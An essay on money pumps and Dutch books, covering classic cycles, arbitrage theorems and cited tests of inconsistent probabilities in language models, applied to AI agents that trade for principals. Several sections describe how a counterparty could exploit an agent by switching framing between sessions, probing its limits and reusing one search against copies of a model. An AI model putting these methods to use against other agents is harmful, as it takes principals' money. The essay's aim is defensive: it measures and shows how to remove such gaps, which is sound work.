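# When a counterparty who controls context can exploit an agent's context-dependent preferences

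## What a money pump is and how a change of context can start one

A money pump is a series of trades, each accepted by an agent, that returns the agent to the goods it started with but leaves it with less money. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it would choose some things over others and is willing to trade accordingly. Philosophers and economists have mostly used money pumps to argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational if a stranger could use it to take all of a person's money through trades the person accepts. But a money pump is also a way to make money, which matters more now that AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for other people. An agent's counterparty, the party on the other side of its trades, often has some control over the setting and wording of the offers the agent receives. If the agent values the same thing differently in different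 settings, the counterparty may be able to sell it that thing in one setting and buy it back for less in another.

### The classic cycle

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the classic case in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), crediting it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can have one of three academic jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs the extra $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. Yet he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. He has a sensible reason for each preference, but together the three preferences form a cycle.

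The department head notices Mr. S.'s preferences. For a bribe of $25, he lets Mr. S. have the associate professorship in place of the assistant one, and for another $25, the full professorship in place of that. He then offers to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, and Mr. S. pays a third $25 bribe. This completes a loop, a series of trades that ends with the goods it began with. Mr. S. is $75 poorer and has the same preferences as before, so the head can start again.

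Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that Mr. S. can't escape by simply declining to pay for swaps. Anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some amount, so some payment, perhaps tiny, still leaves the swap worth making. Foresight is a better escape. If Mr. S. knows that exactly three offers are coming, he can see that he would accept the last one, so taking the full professorship would leave him an assistant professor who has paid three bribes. He therefore stops at the associate job, having paid once for a job he prefers to the one he started with.

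Gustafsson's repair is to put the trade that carries a fee first. In Mr. S.'s case, the head asks for a small fee to let him keep the assistant job without further offers. If he refuses, the head will offer him the full professorship for free, and if he refuses that too, the associate one. Mr. S. reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take associate over assistant, so the second offer is really a choice between full and associate, and he would take full. The first offer is therefore a choice between assistant minus the fee and full. Since he prefers the assistant job even after a small fee, he pays, although he could have kept the job for free by refusing all three offers.

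Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, since losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. He also holds that it does not matter how likely such a set-up is to arise. These stipulations suit an argument about what rationality demands, but they are not much use to a principal, the person or organisation whose money an AI agent spends. The principal loses the same sum whether the counterparty won through better information or through the agent's inconsistent preferences, and has good reason to ask how likely such a loss is.

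The counterpart of a money pump for probabilities is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one at its stated probabilities but that together lose money whatever happens. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* he mentioned it only in passing. In the simplest case, also from the Encyclopedia, an agent gives probability 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. It will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes in $1.02 and pays out exactly $1. Some economists use the term more loosely. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) applies it to a money-losing sequence of trades, which is closer to what happened to Mr. S.

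### Two items and two contexts

Mr. S. needs at least three jobs for his cycle. On the usual definition, which Gustafsson adopts, an agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A. So nobody can strictly prefer each to the other within one ranking, but an agent with more than one ranking can strictly prefer A to B in one and B to A in another.

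An offer's context is everything about how and where it reaches the agent, apart from what is traded and at what price. Suppose an agent holds B, and prefers A to B in one context and B to A in another. In the first context, it pays a dollar to swap B for A. The counterparty then changes the context, and the agent pays a dollar to swap A for B. It now holds B again and has lost two dollars. The agent's ranking within each context may be perfectly consistent over a thousand items, so a test confined to one context will not detect the reversal. When one of the two items is cash, the reversal is a valuation gap, in which the agent will pay more for a thing in one context than it would accept for it in the other. The counterparty earns the gap minus the cost of changing the context.

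In standard economic theory, a choice function picks one item from every menu. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, add a second argument, so that the function picks one item for every pair of a menu and a frame *f*. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as the order of names on a ballot or the option that an online shop has marked as the default. In one important class of cases, each frame has its own complete ordering of the items, and the agent picks the best available item by that ordering. One of their examples is a person who picks the best available item when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. This person's choice between any two items reverses with the mood, although the choices within each mood are consistent.

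A frame effect does not always make a money pump possible. Salant and Rubinstein also describe someone who keeps a default *x* unless an alternative *a* beats it by more than a bonus, that is, unless *u*(*a*) > *u*(*x*) + *β*(*x*), where *u* is how good he thinks each item is and *β* is the pull of the default. If the default is always the thing he already owns and *β* is positive, he cannot trade in a loop, because every trade he accepts raises *u* and a loop would have to return *u* to its starting value. But if a seller chooses the default, the same bias lets the seller control the person's choice between A and B whenever their scores differ by less than the bonus, because he takes whichever one is marked as the default.

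So who sets *f* matters a great deal. *Competitive Framing* (Spiegler, 2013) models a market in which the sellers set it. Each of two firms chooses a product and a costless marketing message, and the two messages together determine the probability that the consumer ends up in a given frame. One illustration is a bar chart of two prices, 0.80 and 0.84. If the axis runs from 0 to 1, the difference takes up 4% of the chart's height. If it starts at 0.5 instead, the difference takes up 8%. A consumer who ignores differences below 6% picks the cheaper product only in the second case.

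Stated probabilities can shift in the same way. Spiegler borrows a model in which people give equal weight to every event that an offer lists separately. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. If the offer lists "1 or 2" and "3", the agent gives "1 or 2" a probability of 1/2. If it lists "1", "2" and "3", the agent gives outcomes 1 and 2 a combined probability of 2/3. A counterparty could use the longer list to sell the agent a ticket that pays $1 if 1 or 2 occurs for 66 cents, then use the shorter list to buy it back for 51 cents. The agent would lose 15 cents whichever outcome occurred.

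In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) independently developed a framework much like Salant and Rubinstein's, with "ancillary conditions" in place of frames. In their framework, *x* unambiguously beats *y* if the agent never picks *y* from a menu that contains *x*, whatever the ancillary condition. They proved that this relation has no cycles, however erratic the agent's choices, so nobody can money-pump a planner who counts a change as an improvement only when the new option unambiguously beats the old one. The proof requires the agent's choices from every finite menu. With choices from pairs alone, Mr. S.'s cycle returns. Still, the theorem shows that safety from pumps does not require full coherence, meaning preferences that fit one consistent ranking in every context. The limitation is that the relation does not rank two options when the agent's choices between them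 conflict across contexts.

### When a context is only a frame

Someone who pays $20 for an umbrella in a downpour and sells it for $5 the next sunny morning has the same goods as before and $15 less. This is not a money pump, because an umbrella is worth more in the rain and the $15 bought a dry walk home. The weather is part of the context of the offer, but it changes what the umbrella is worth to the person carrying it, whereas a frame is a feature of context that does not change that worth. Salant and Rubinstein make the same distinction with the example of a matchmaker who must choose a man for a particular woman. The choice rightly depends on who the woman is, because a match with a different woman is a different outcome.

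To decide whether a feature belongs to the goods or to the circumstances of the choice, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the cars keep their colours, so colour belongs to the goods. An arbitrary number that the person happened to see just before choosing would not carry over to the planner's decision, so it belongs to the circumstances. Hunger counts as part of the goods, since a meal is a different experience to a hungry person. The test is easy to apply to an AI agent because the principal has already delegated the decision. The principal will stand in the rain whichever program bought the umbrella, but will never see the order in which the search results listed the umbrellas, so only the rain counts as part of the goods. Some cases are harder to classify, since an unusual package may,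 as Spiegler points out, attract attention and also be useful. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will draw the line in different places.

A standard reply to the charge is that the agent may care about the situation itself. Davidson and colleagues use it to defend the rule that preferences should not be circular. If a man prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* today, and *z* to *x* tomorrow, then *x*-today and *x*-tomorrow are different alternatives, so his preferences are not circular. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers staying at home to a trip to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options. Staying at home would then be cowardly, which makes it a different alternative from staying at home when the other option is Rome.

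The reply could defend any sequence of choices, because anyone free to describe the options as they like can relabel them until the choices look consistent. Gustafsson therefore allows a distinction between two outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. What an agent may rationally care about is a deep question when it spends its own money, but when it spends a principal's money, the question is mostly settled by asking the principal. The money-pump charge then holds only where the principal would call the two situations the same. Few principals would say that headphones at the top of a list are a different good from the same headphones on the third line. But a principal might well say that he does not want to reward shops that use countdown timers, and in that case an agent that offers less when it sees a timer is doing what he wants.

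A change of mind does not create a money pump either. Davidson and colleagues would withdraw their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had reconsidered one of his rankings between choices. The department head cannot restore a preference that Mr. S. has abandoned. But an agent whose preferences depend on context still has both rankings, so anyone who can restore the first context can restore the first ranking.

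### A pump and a single bad trade

Framing can cost an agent money even without a loop of trades. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, call an agent vulnerable to exploitation when a profit-seeking trader can offer it a harmful transaction that it will accept, so one transaction is enough. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, study frames that make a product more attractive at the point of sale. The buyer encounters the frame only there, so the extra attraction probably fades after the sale, and he has overpaid once for a product he would no longer buy at that price.

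An auditor can detect a completed money pump without knowing what the goods are worth, because the accounts show that the agent has the same goods and less money. To detect an overpayment, the auditor needs a standard of value, such as the market price or what the principal would have paid after considering the purchase calmly. A hundred overpayments for a hundred gadgets are not a money pump, because the agent has the gadgets, but they may well add up to a larger loss.

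A pump across contexts is also harder to carry out than a single overpayment, which requires only one frame, because the pump has to work on the same agent in two opposed frames, one after the other. Spiegler notes that psychologists usually show each frame to a separate group of people, because someone who has seen both often sees through the effect. Human buyers therefore have some natural protection against pumps that they lack against a single bad purchase.

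An AI agent built on a language model may have less protection against a counterparty who changes the context. The model generates its next words, and so the agent's next action, from the text in its context. Some of that text is the principal's instructions, but much of the rest comes from other people, through product pages, search results and the counterparty's own messages. Each run of the agent, or session, has its own context and often no memory of other sessions. A counterparty could therefore show one frame to one session and the opposite frame to the next, as a psychologist might with two groups of subjects, while the same principal pays for both.

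## Work out what the counterparty could gain

Whether a counterparty would do this depends on how much it would earn. Suppose an agent values an item at 100 in one context and 90 in another, a valuation gap of 10. The counterparty sells the agent the item for 100 in the first context, switches the agent to the second, buys the item back for 90, and switches the agent back. The agent now has the same goods as before and 10 less money.

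But suppose the counterparty pays 2 for each switch and a fee of 1 per item for each trade. The loop contains two switches and two trades, so the profit on one item is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. With ten items, the gap brings in 100 and the trading fees come to 20, but the switches still cost only 4 because one change of context affects every item the agent then trades. The profit is 100 − 4 − 20 = 76, nineteen times the profit on one item.

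In general, if *g* is the gap, *n* the number of items, *s* the cost of one switch and *t* the cost of trading one item once, then

profit = *ng* − 2*s* − 2*tn*.

A counterparty that wanted only one round could skip the switch back and save 2. The formula includes the switch back because it makes the loop repeatable. Armstrong's *Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes strong money pumps, which restore the starting position exactly, from weak ones, in which some gamble is resolved along the way. A trader can run a strong pump until the victim runs out of cash or changes its preferences, while a weak one pays only once per set-up.

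The formula assumes that the counterparty knows both of the agent's limits exactly. If it leaves a margin for error by selling at 98 and buying at 92, it collects 6 per item instead of 10. If the gap also varies with quantity, the counterparty adds items until the gap on the next one no longer covers two trading fees. The principal loses more than the counterparty gains, because 24 of the 100 it loses on ten items goes to fees and switching.

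### What the loop requires

The counterparty can make money this way only if four conditions hold: the agent's valuations differ between contexts, the counterparty can change the context, switching costs less than the trades bring in, and the agent is able and willing to sell in one context what it bought in the other. If any condition is missing, the loop fails, but the agent may still lose money.

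The gap has to be larger than the counterparty's fees. The tiny payment that is enough for the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* would not cover them, and in the example a gap of 2 or less would leave nothing to pay for the switches, however many items were traded. But an agent with no gap can still be wrong in every context. If it always values a gadget at 100 and shops sell it for 60, anyone can buy one in a shop and sell it to the agent for a profit of 40, ten times what the loop earns on one item. Mr. S.'s cycle of three jobs is also still possible without a gap, because it needs only one context.

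A counterparty that cannot change the context may still be able to recognise it. If the agent's valuation changes with the time of day, or with what else the agent has been reading, the counterparty can sell when the valuation is high and wait for it to fall. This avoids switching costs, but the counterparty has to wait and cannot choose how often the opportunity arises.

High switching costs protect the agent less than they seem to, because the counterparty can spread them over more items. If each switch cost 50, the counterparty would lose 20 on a loop with ten items but gain 4 on a loop with thirteen. Even if no feasible quantity covers the switching costs, the counterparty can make a single sale at 100 to an agent that is already in the expensive context.

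Finally, the agent may be unable to resell the item after the switch. The item might be a hotel room for last night, or the second session might have no authority to sell what the first one bought. The agent then keeps an item it bought for 100, and its loss depends on what the item is worth to the principal. If the item is worth 95, the purchase lost 5, and reselling at 90 would have lost another 5. If it is worth 70, the purchase lost 30, and reselling at 90 would have recovered 20. So a ban on resale stops the loop, but in the second case it also raises the loss from 10 to 30, as much as the agent would lose in three rounds of the loop.

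### The margin that removes the profit

The agent can protect itself with a margin *m*, a minimum gain that it demands before it makes any trade. It then buys only at *m* below its valuation and sells only at *m* above it. The counterparty can sell at no more than 100 − *m* and must pay at least 90 + *m* to buy back, so each unit of margin costs it two units per item. Its profit on *n* items falls to

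*n*(10 − 2*m* − 2) − 4,

which reaches zero when *m* = 4 − 2/*n*.

| Items in the loop | Profit with no margin | Smallest margin that removes it | Agent buys at | Agent sells at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 98 | 92 |
| 10 | 76 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 93.8 |
| 100 | 796 | 3.98 | 96.02 | 93.98 |

A margin of 4 is enough for any quantity. The counterparty then sells at 96 and buys back at 94, and the two trading fees use up the difference of 2. If switching and trading were both free, the agent would need a margin of 5, half the gap, so that it bought at 95 in one context and sold at 95 in the other.

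The quantity matters because the counterparty often gets to choose it. Suppose the designers tested the agent on single items and settled on a margin of 2. A loop with ten items would still earn the counterparty 36. Brown and Zastawniak (2019), in *Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing under fixed and proportional transaction costs*, proved a general result of this kind for financial markets where traders pay a fixed charge per transaction as well as a spread between buying and selling prices. They showed that the size of the fixed charge doesn't affect whether the market offers arbitrage, meaning a trade that starts from nothing, cannot lose and might gain. Anyone who finds a sure profit per share, however small, can buy enough shares to cover the charge. The agent can therefore count on switching costs only if something else limits the quantity, such as a spending cap or the counterparty's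 stock.

Fixed charges do matter when the profit is not certain. In one of Brown and Zastawniak's examples, a share costs 1 today and will be worth either 2 or 1 tomorrow. With no charge, the buyer may gain and cannot lose. With a charge, the buyer loses the charge whenever the price stays at 1, no matter how many shares he holds. Similarly, a counterparty whose attempts to switch the context sometimes fail can still profit on average, but is no longer certain to profit.

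People seem to have something like a margin already. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, review surveys in which the typical price people ask to give something up is often several times what they would pay to get it. They suggest that this reluctance also tends to prevent cycles of trades. Someone who would pay 50 for a mug and ask 100 to part with it is safe from such a cycle until a change of context halves the asking price. A program that uses a single figure as both its buying limit and its selling limit has no such margin. Its designers can add one, but the agent will then turn down some good trades.

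### Many goods and many contexts

A real agent deals in more than one item and meets more than two contexts, and a profitable loop could involve several of each. A graph can cover them all, with a point for each thing the agent could hold in each context. An arrow connects one point to another if the counterparty can move the agent between them, either with a trade the agent accepts or by switching the context. The number on each arrow is the most the counterparty can net from that step, after fees and the agent's margin. In the example with one item and no margin, the four steps net 99, −2, −91 and −2, for a total of 4.

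A price list assigns a price to every point. It fits if no arrow nets the counterparty more than the price at the arrow's end minus the price at its start. No loop is profitable exactly when some price list fits. This is a standard theorem about networks, and *Interval Orders with Two Interval Lengths* (Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk, 2017) gives a short proof, which carries over as follows.

If a list fits, the counterparty's total gain around any loop is zero or less. At each step it nets at most the change in list price, and these changes cancel out because the loop ends where it began.

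Conversely, suppose no loop is profitable. Let the list price of each point be the most the counterparty could net on any route ending there, counting standing still as a route that nets zero. Cutting a loop out of a route never lowers what the counterparty nets, so we only need to compare the finitely many routes that visit no point twice, and one of them must be best. For any arrow from X to Y, the best route to X followed by that arrow is a route to Y. The list price of Y is therefore at least the list price of X plus whatever the arrow nets, as a fitting list requires.

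Because of the arrows that stand for switches, the prices of the same holding in two contexts on a fitting list can differ by at most the cost of a switch. If the holding is a lot of ten items and a switch costs 2, the prices can differ by up to 0.2 per item. With no limit on quantity, the allowed difference per item falls to zero, and each item needs a single price for all contexts. That price must be within *m* + *t* of the agent's valuation in each context. In the example with a margin of 4 and a trading fee of 1, the acceptable ranges are 95 to 105 in the first context and 85 to 95 in the second, so a price of 95 fits both. With a margin of 3, the ranges are 96 to 104 and 86 to 94. No price fits both, and the counterparty makes 2 per item before it pays for the switches.

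If the agent trades a single kind of item for money, only its highest and lowest valuations matter, and contexts with valuations in between add no danger. Swaps among several goods are harder to check, because every pair of goods can look safe while a longer loop is profitable. Munro and Sugden found such a loop in a theory by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people judge every trade as a gain and a loss relative to what they have now. In Munro and Sugden's example, a person can hold (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1) units of two goods. Moving from (1, 3) to (2, 2) is worth 12 for the unit gained and −10 for the unit lost, a net 2. Moving on to (3, 1) is worth another 2. Moving directly back to (1, 3) is worth 3, because losing two units of the first good is only slightly worse than losing one (−14 against −13), while gaining two units of the second is worth 17.

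Here the person's holdings set the context, so each trade changes it at no extra cost to the counterparty. If one point of value is worth one unit of money, the loop earns the counterparty 7, and the margin and fee together must reach 7/3, or about 2.33, per trade to remove the profit. No loop between only two of the bundles earns the counterparty anything. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people actually trade in such cycles, and they built their theory to rule these cycles out.

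*Non-conservative optimal transport* (Kováčová, Menz and Patel, 2025) proves the matching theorem for goods that trade at a rate, as currencies do, instead of for a sum of money. A consistent set of prices exists exactly when nobody can turn one unit of an asset into more than one by trading around a loop. The proof takes logarithms to turn the product of rates around a loop into a sum, then finds list prices from best routes as above. The paper also points out that quoted prices can include a fee per share but not a flat fee. Trading fees and switching costs differ in the same way.

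### The same result for securities and for bets

An agent with a margin behaves like a dealer who posts one price at which he buys and a higher one at which he sells. Jouini and Kallal (1995), in *Martingale and Arbitrage in securities markets with transaction cost*, showed that a market with a spread between the two prices offers no arbitrage exactly when some hidden price stays inside the spread at every date and is a martingale. A hidden price is a martingale if its expected value at the next date always equals its current value, under some assignment of probabilities that rules out no possible outcome. If the counterparty knows for certain which context comes next, the next hidden price is also certain, so it must equal the current one. The condition then becomes the one above, a single price inside the agent's spread in every context. Schachermayer (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem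 of Asset Pricing under Proportional Transaction Costs*, proved a version for many assets that trade directly against one another.

Zhang (2026), in *Discrete asset pricing under transaction costs and model uncertainty*, gives a short proof for a single trading period and also treats traders who cannot sell what they do not own. The condition is weaker for these traders because the hidden price may be expected to fall, but not to rise. So a counterparty that doesn't already hold the asset cannot profit from a switch that only lowers the agent's valuation. It has to buy from the agent in the context where the valuation is low, then bring back the context where it is high.

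The version for bets comes from the statistician Peter Walley, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates it. The agent gives each claim an interval instead of one probability. It will pay up to the lower end for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and it will sell such a ticket for the upper end or more. The agent avoids a sure loss exactly when one coherent set of probabilities fits inside all the intervals. The earlier agent gave "1 or 2" a probability of 2/3 when the offer listed the outcomes separately and 1/2 when it did not. If it widens each figure by 1/12 on either side, the two intervals meet at 7/12. It then buys the ticket for at most about 58.3 cents and sells it for at least that much, so the counterparty earns nothing from the loop.

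Dragonevskiy also describes how a language model could develop such a gap. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, each with a recognisable style. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability in the first author's style than in the second's. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a trader can sell the model a ticket in the first style, buy it back in the second, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

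An agent is safe from loops as long as its valuations differ between contexts by no more than the cost of a round trip. That cost is 2(*m* + *t*) per item, plus 2*s*/*n* if something limits the quantity to *n*.

### The cost of finding the gap

So far we have assumed that the counterparty knows both valuations from the start. In practice it has to find them, and it pays for the search before it earns anything. If the search costs 1,000, the counterparty recovers that cost in the fourteenth round of a loop that earns 76 per round, but needs 250 rounds of a loop that earns 4. If many agents are copies of one model, the counterparty can search once and use the result against all of them.

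*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) concerns a measure of how much money an arbitrageur could extract from a shopper with a given record of purchases. Averaging over all the profitable loops soon becomes impractical because the number of potential loops grows so quickly. For *n* recorded choices, it is the sum, over every length *j* from 2 to *n*, of the number of ways to pick *j* choices times (*j* − 1)!. Three choices give 5 loops, five give 84, and ten give 1,112,073.

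But a counterparty needs only one profitable loop, not the average. If it already has the drawing, it can look for a loop with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes that Kováčová and colleagues recommend for checking a market. The computation grows roughly with the number of points times the number of arrows, so it is practical even with thousands of points. The agent's designers can run the same check.

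Finding the numbers on the arrows is likely to be the larger expense. If the counterparty knows only that the agent's limit for an item is between 0 and 128, each offer the agent accepts or refuses can halve that range. The counterparty then needs seven offers to find the limit to within 1, and fourteen to do so in two contexts. Some of these offers will become trades at poor prices. The expense also grows with each item and context the counterparty tries.

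With bets, an attacker can find an exploit more easily than a designer can rule them all out. Dragonevskiy notes that checking whether all of an agent's probabilities fit together is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. A designer who wants to certify full coherence faces this problem. Checking every group of claims up to a fixed small size is much easier, and a trader looking for a gap between contexts only needs to find one claim that the agent prices differently in two of them.

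Dragonevskiy also tested whether a program could learn to find such bets. A small neural network divided its budget among eight sets of bets against a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four of the sets could yield a guaranteed profit, and the other four were decoys that never could. The network's only inputs were the model's prices and surface features, such as whether a sentence contained a negation. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine sets, up from about half. The task was easier than a real search, because half the candidates were genuine and the network had direct access to the model's probabilities. A counterparty in a shop or a negotiation would have to make offers to learn the prices, and most of the pairs it tried might show no usable gap.

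## Measure how much the agent's valuations differ between contexts

The valuation gap is the one quantity determining the counterparty's profit that designers can measure before anyone tries to exploit the agent. Measuring it is also easier for them than for a counterparty, because they can ask the agent for its limits directly instead of learning them through offers.

### How to run the test

The designers start by listing the contexts that a counterparty could produce, such as different orders of the same search results, product descriptions in different tones, a message in another language, or a fresh session. They remove from the list any feature that the principal would count as part of the goods. In each remaining context, they ask the agent for the most it would pay for an item and the least it would accept to sell it, keeping everything else the same. Each question needs its own session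 because an agent that can see its earlier answer is likely to stay close to it, and a counterparty who can open a new session will not leave that answer in view.

The designers also have to repeat each question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent's answers within a context have a standard deviation of 5. After 50 sessions in each context, each average is uncertain by 5/√50, or about 0.7, and the difference between two averages by about 1. A measured gap of 10 is then almost certainly real, while a gap of 1 may be noise. Testing more contexts makes larger gaps likely by chance. With 20 contexts and no real gap, the highest and lowest averages would still typically differ by about 2.6. The designers should therefore measure the gap between the two most extreme contexts again in new sessions.

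Random variation can cost the agent money too. If the agent usually pays up to 100 but would pay 108 in one session out of twenty, a seller who can open sessions freely can keep asking for 108 until the agent accepts. The seller doesn't need to change the context to do this, so removing the gap between contexts would not stop it. The designers should therefore record the spread of answers within each context separately from that gap.

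The last step is to calculate the largest profit that the answers would guarantee a counterparty. For one item, this is the agent's highest buying limit in any context minus its lowest selling limit in any other, less the costs of the loop. For several items, the designers can put the limits on the graph of holdings and contexts and search it for a profitable loop, while bets have a separate method.

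### Finding the best set of bets

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats each probability a model states as the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0, measured in standard deviations, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. It gave 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. The two parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. A trader can buy a ticket on each part from the model and sell it a ticket on the whole. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the trader keeps 3.34 cents. Since this took three tickets, the profit is 0.0334/3, or 0.0111 per unit staked.

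To find the best such set of bets among any number of events, let *pᵢ* be the stated probability of event *i* and *bᵢ* the number of tickets on it that the trader buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses the numbers *bᵢ* to maximise

the smallest value, over all outcomes *j*, of Σ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*), subject to Σ |*bᵢ*| ≤ 1.

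This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. It avoids the difficulty of certifying full coherence only because there are few enough outcomes to list. In this test, one day's return has four possible outcomes, but four days' returns have 256 possible combinations.

Andrews and Sarkar also prove that the guaranteed profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the agent's answers consistent. In the example, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes the parts sum to the whole. The agent therefore needs a margin of the same size. If it bought every ticket for 1.11 cents less than its stated probability and sold every ticket for 1.11 cents more, the trader would earn nothing.

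For the full experiment, Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days (pairs of a stock and a date) and showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible next returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session. Including variants of the test, they sent 365,100 queries to 15 models. The guaranteed profit available against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 0.0021 per unit staked and was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. At the other extreme, the average for Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.1994.

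The models differed far less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared error of their forecasts, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but someone choosing between two models by accuracy could easily miss a large difference in how much a trader could take from each.

The researchers tested their variants only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one set, they inserted a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Some notes were arguably relevant, such as one saying the person felt optimistic about the stock, but others mentioned that the person had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from the optimistic note and from one in which the person said they knew little about forecasting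 but had a gut feeling of 70%. Noise explains little of the inconsistency, since 95% of the answers were identical across five repetitions.

When the researchers asked all 14 questions in one query, the profit fell almost to zero, so the inconsistency largely disappeared for this model and these questions. A user who can ask for a full set of forecasts together may therefore avoid much of the problem. But a test that uses a single questionnaire could miss the inconsistency, and a counterparty could still find it by asking one question per session.

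### The gap between two ways of asking

A low profit on this test does not rule out a valuation gap, because the test only compares answers given under the same style of prompt. A model's answers can be perfectly consistent within each of two styles even if it gives the same claim a higher probability in one style than in the other.

The notes about coffee and batteries give some indirect evidence of a gap. The guaranteed profit cannot change by more than the largest change in any answer. So if a note raises the profit from 0.002 to 0.02, at least one of the 14 answers must have moved by 0.018 or more. A direct test would ask each question with and without the note and pair the two answers. The linear program can handle this if the designers enter the same event twice, once for each context. The guaranteed profit from that pair alone is half the difference between the two probabilities per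 unit staked, because the trader has to trade two tickets.

Training a model to predict text can create such a gap, as in the earlier example of two equally common authors who disagree about a claim. Dragonevskiy proves how large the gap will be. Let the author who asserts the claim write in style 1 with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2, and let the author who denies it write in style 2 with the same probability. The number *ρ* measures how well style identifies the author: it is 0 if both write alike and 1 if style gives the author away completely. Each style then accounts for half of the text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passage in style 1 comes from the author who asserts the claim is

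½ × (1 + *ρ*)/2 ÷ ½ = (1 + *ρ*)/2.

In style 2, the probability is (1 − *ρ*)/2. A model that predicts this text perfectly will assign these probabilities to the claim. The difference between them, *ρ*, is a trader's guaranteed profit per ticket, or *ρ*/2 per unit staked. More text or a larger model would not shrink this gap, because the theorem already assumes perfect prediction. But the theorem covers only training on prediction, so it does not establish how large the gap is in a model further trained to act as an assistant.

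An obvious objection is that the model has made no mistake, because style is evidence in the training text and a good forecaster should use evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that style is evidence about who wrote a passage. Once the model is in use, whoever asks the question chooses its style, and that choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. This reply covers only changes of wording that the people deploying the model regard as preserving the meaning. It doesn't cover, for example, clumsy English in an advertisement for an expensive watch, which may be a reason to doubt that the watch is genuine. The reply is most convincing in the case that matters here, where a counterparty can write in either style with little effort and picks whichever one suits the trade.

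In experiment E-A0, Dragonevskiy measured the gap in four small models. The questions covered facts, such as capital cities and mountain heights, and statements about fictional things. Two of the formats were a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The table gives the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which cannot exceed 0.5 for a pair of bets on one claim.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between the two formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
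|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.151 means the smallest model's two probabilities for the same claim differed by about 0.30 on average. For a quarter of the claims, they differed by more than 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 3-billion one, so size alone did not eliminate these differences. The 7-billion model's inconsistencies were concentrated in comparisons of mountains and rivers, and it was almost perfectly consistent about capitals.

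Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to judge the project by the profits within a format and to abandon it if they were below 0.05, as they all were. The comparison between formats came only from a later look at the same data. It has since held up on other claims, where the smallest model, before any further training, again gave a profit of about 0.10. The larger Qwen models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for almost everything. A model that does this can pass many tests of consistency even if its answers are often wrong, so the low profits within a format may make these models look better than they are.

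The experiment also shows how a fault in the test can look like a gap. Dragonevskiy read each probability from the first fragment of text the model was likely to produce. In the first run, a Cyrillic letter used to label one of the answers matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. A third format, with numbered answers, barely agreed with the other two, so Dragonevskiy left it out of the comparison. An auditor who finds a very large gap should first check whether the agent understood the question and the software read the answer correctly.

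Larger models show a similar pattern across conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026) built 30 small sets of forecasting questions and gave them to three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Some sets paired an event with its opposite, some raised a threshold step by step, and some described one event in two ways. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and question type. When the questions were asked one after another in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

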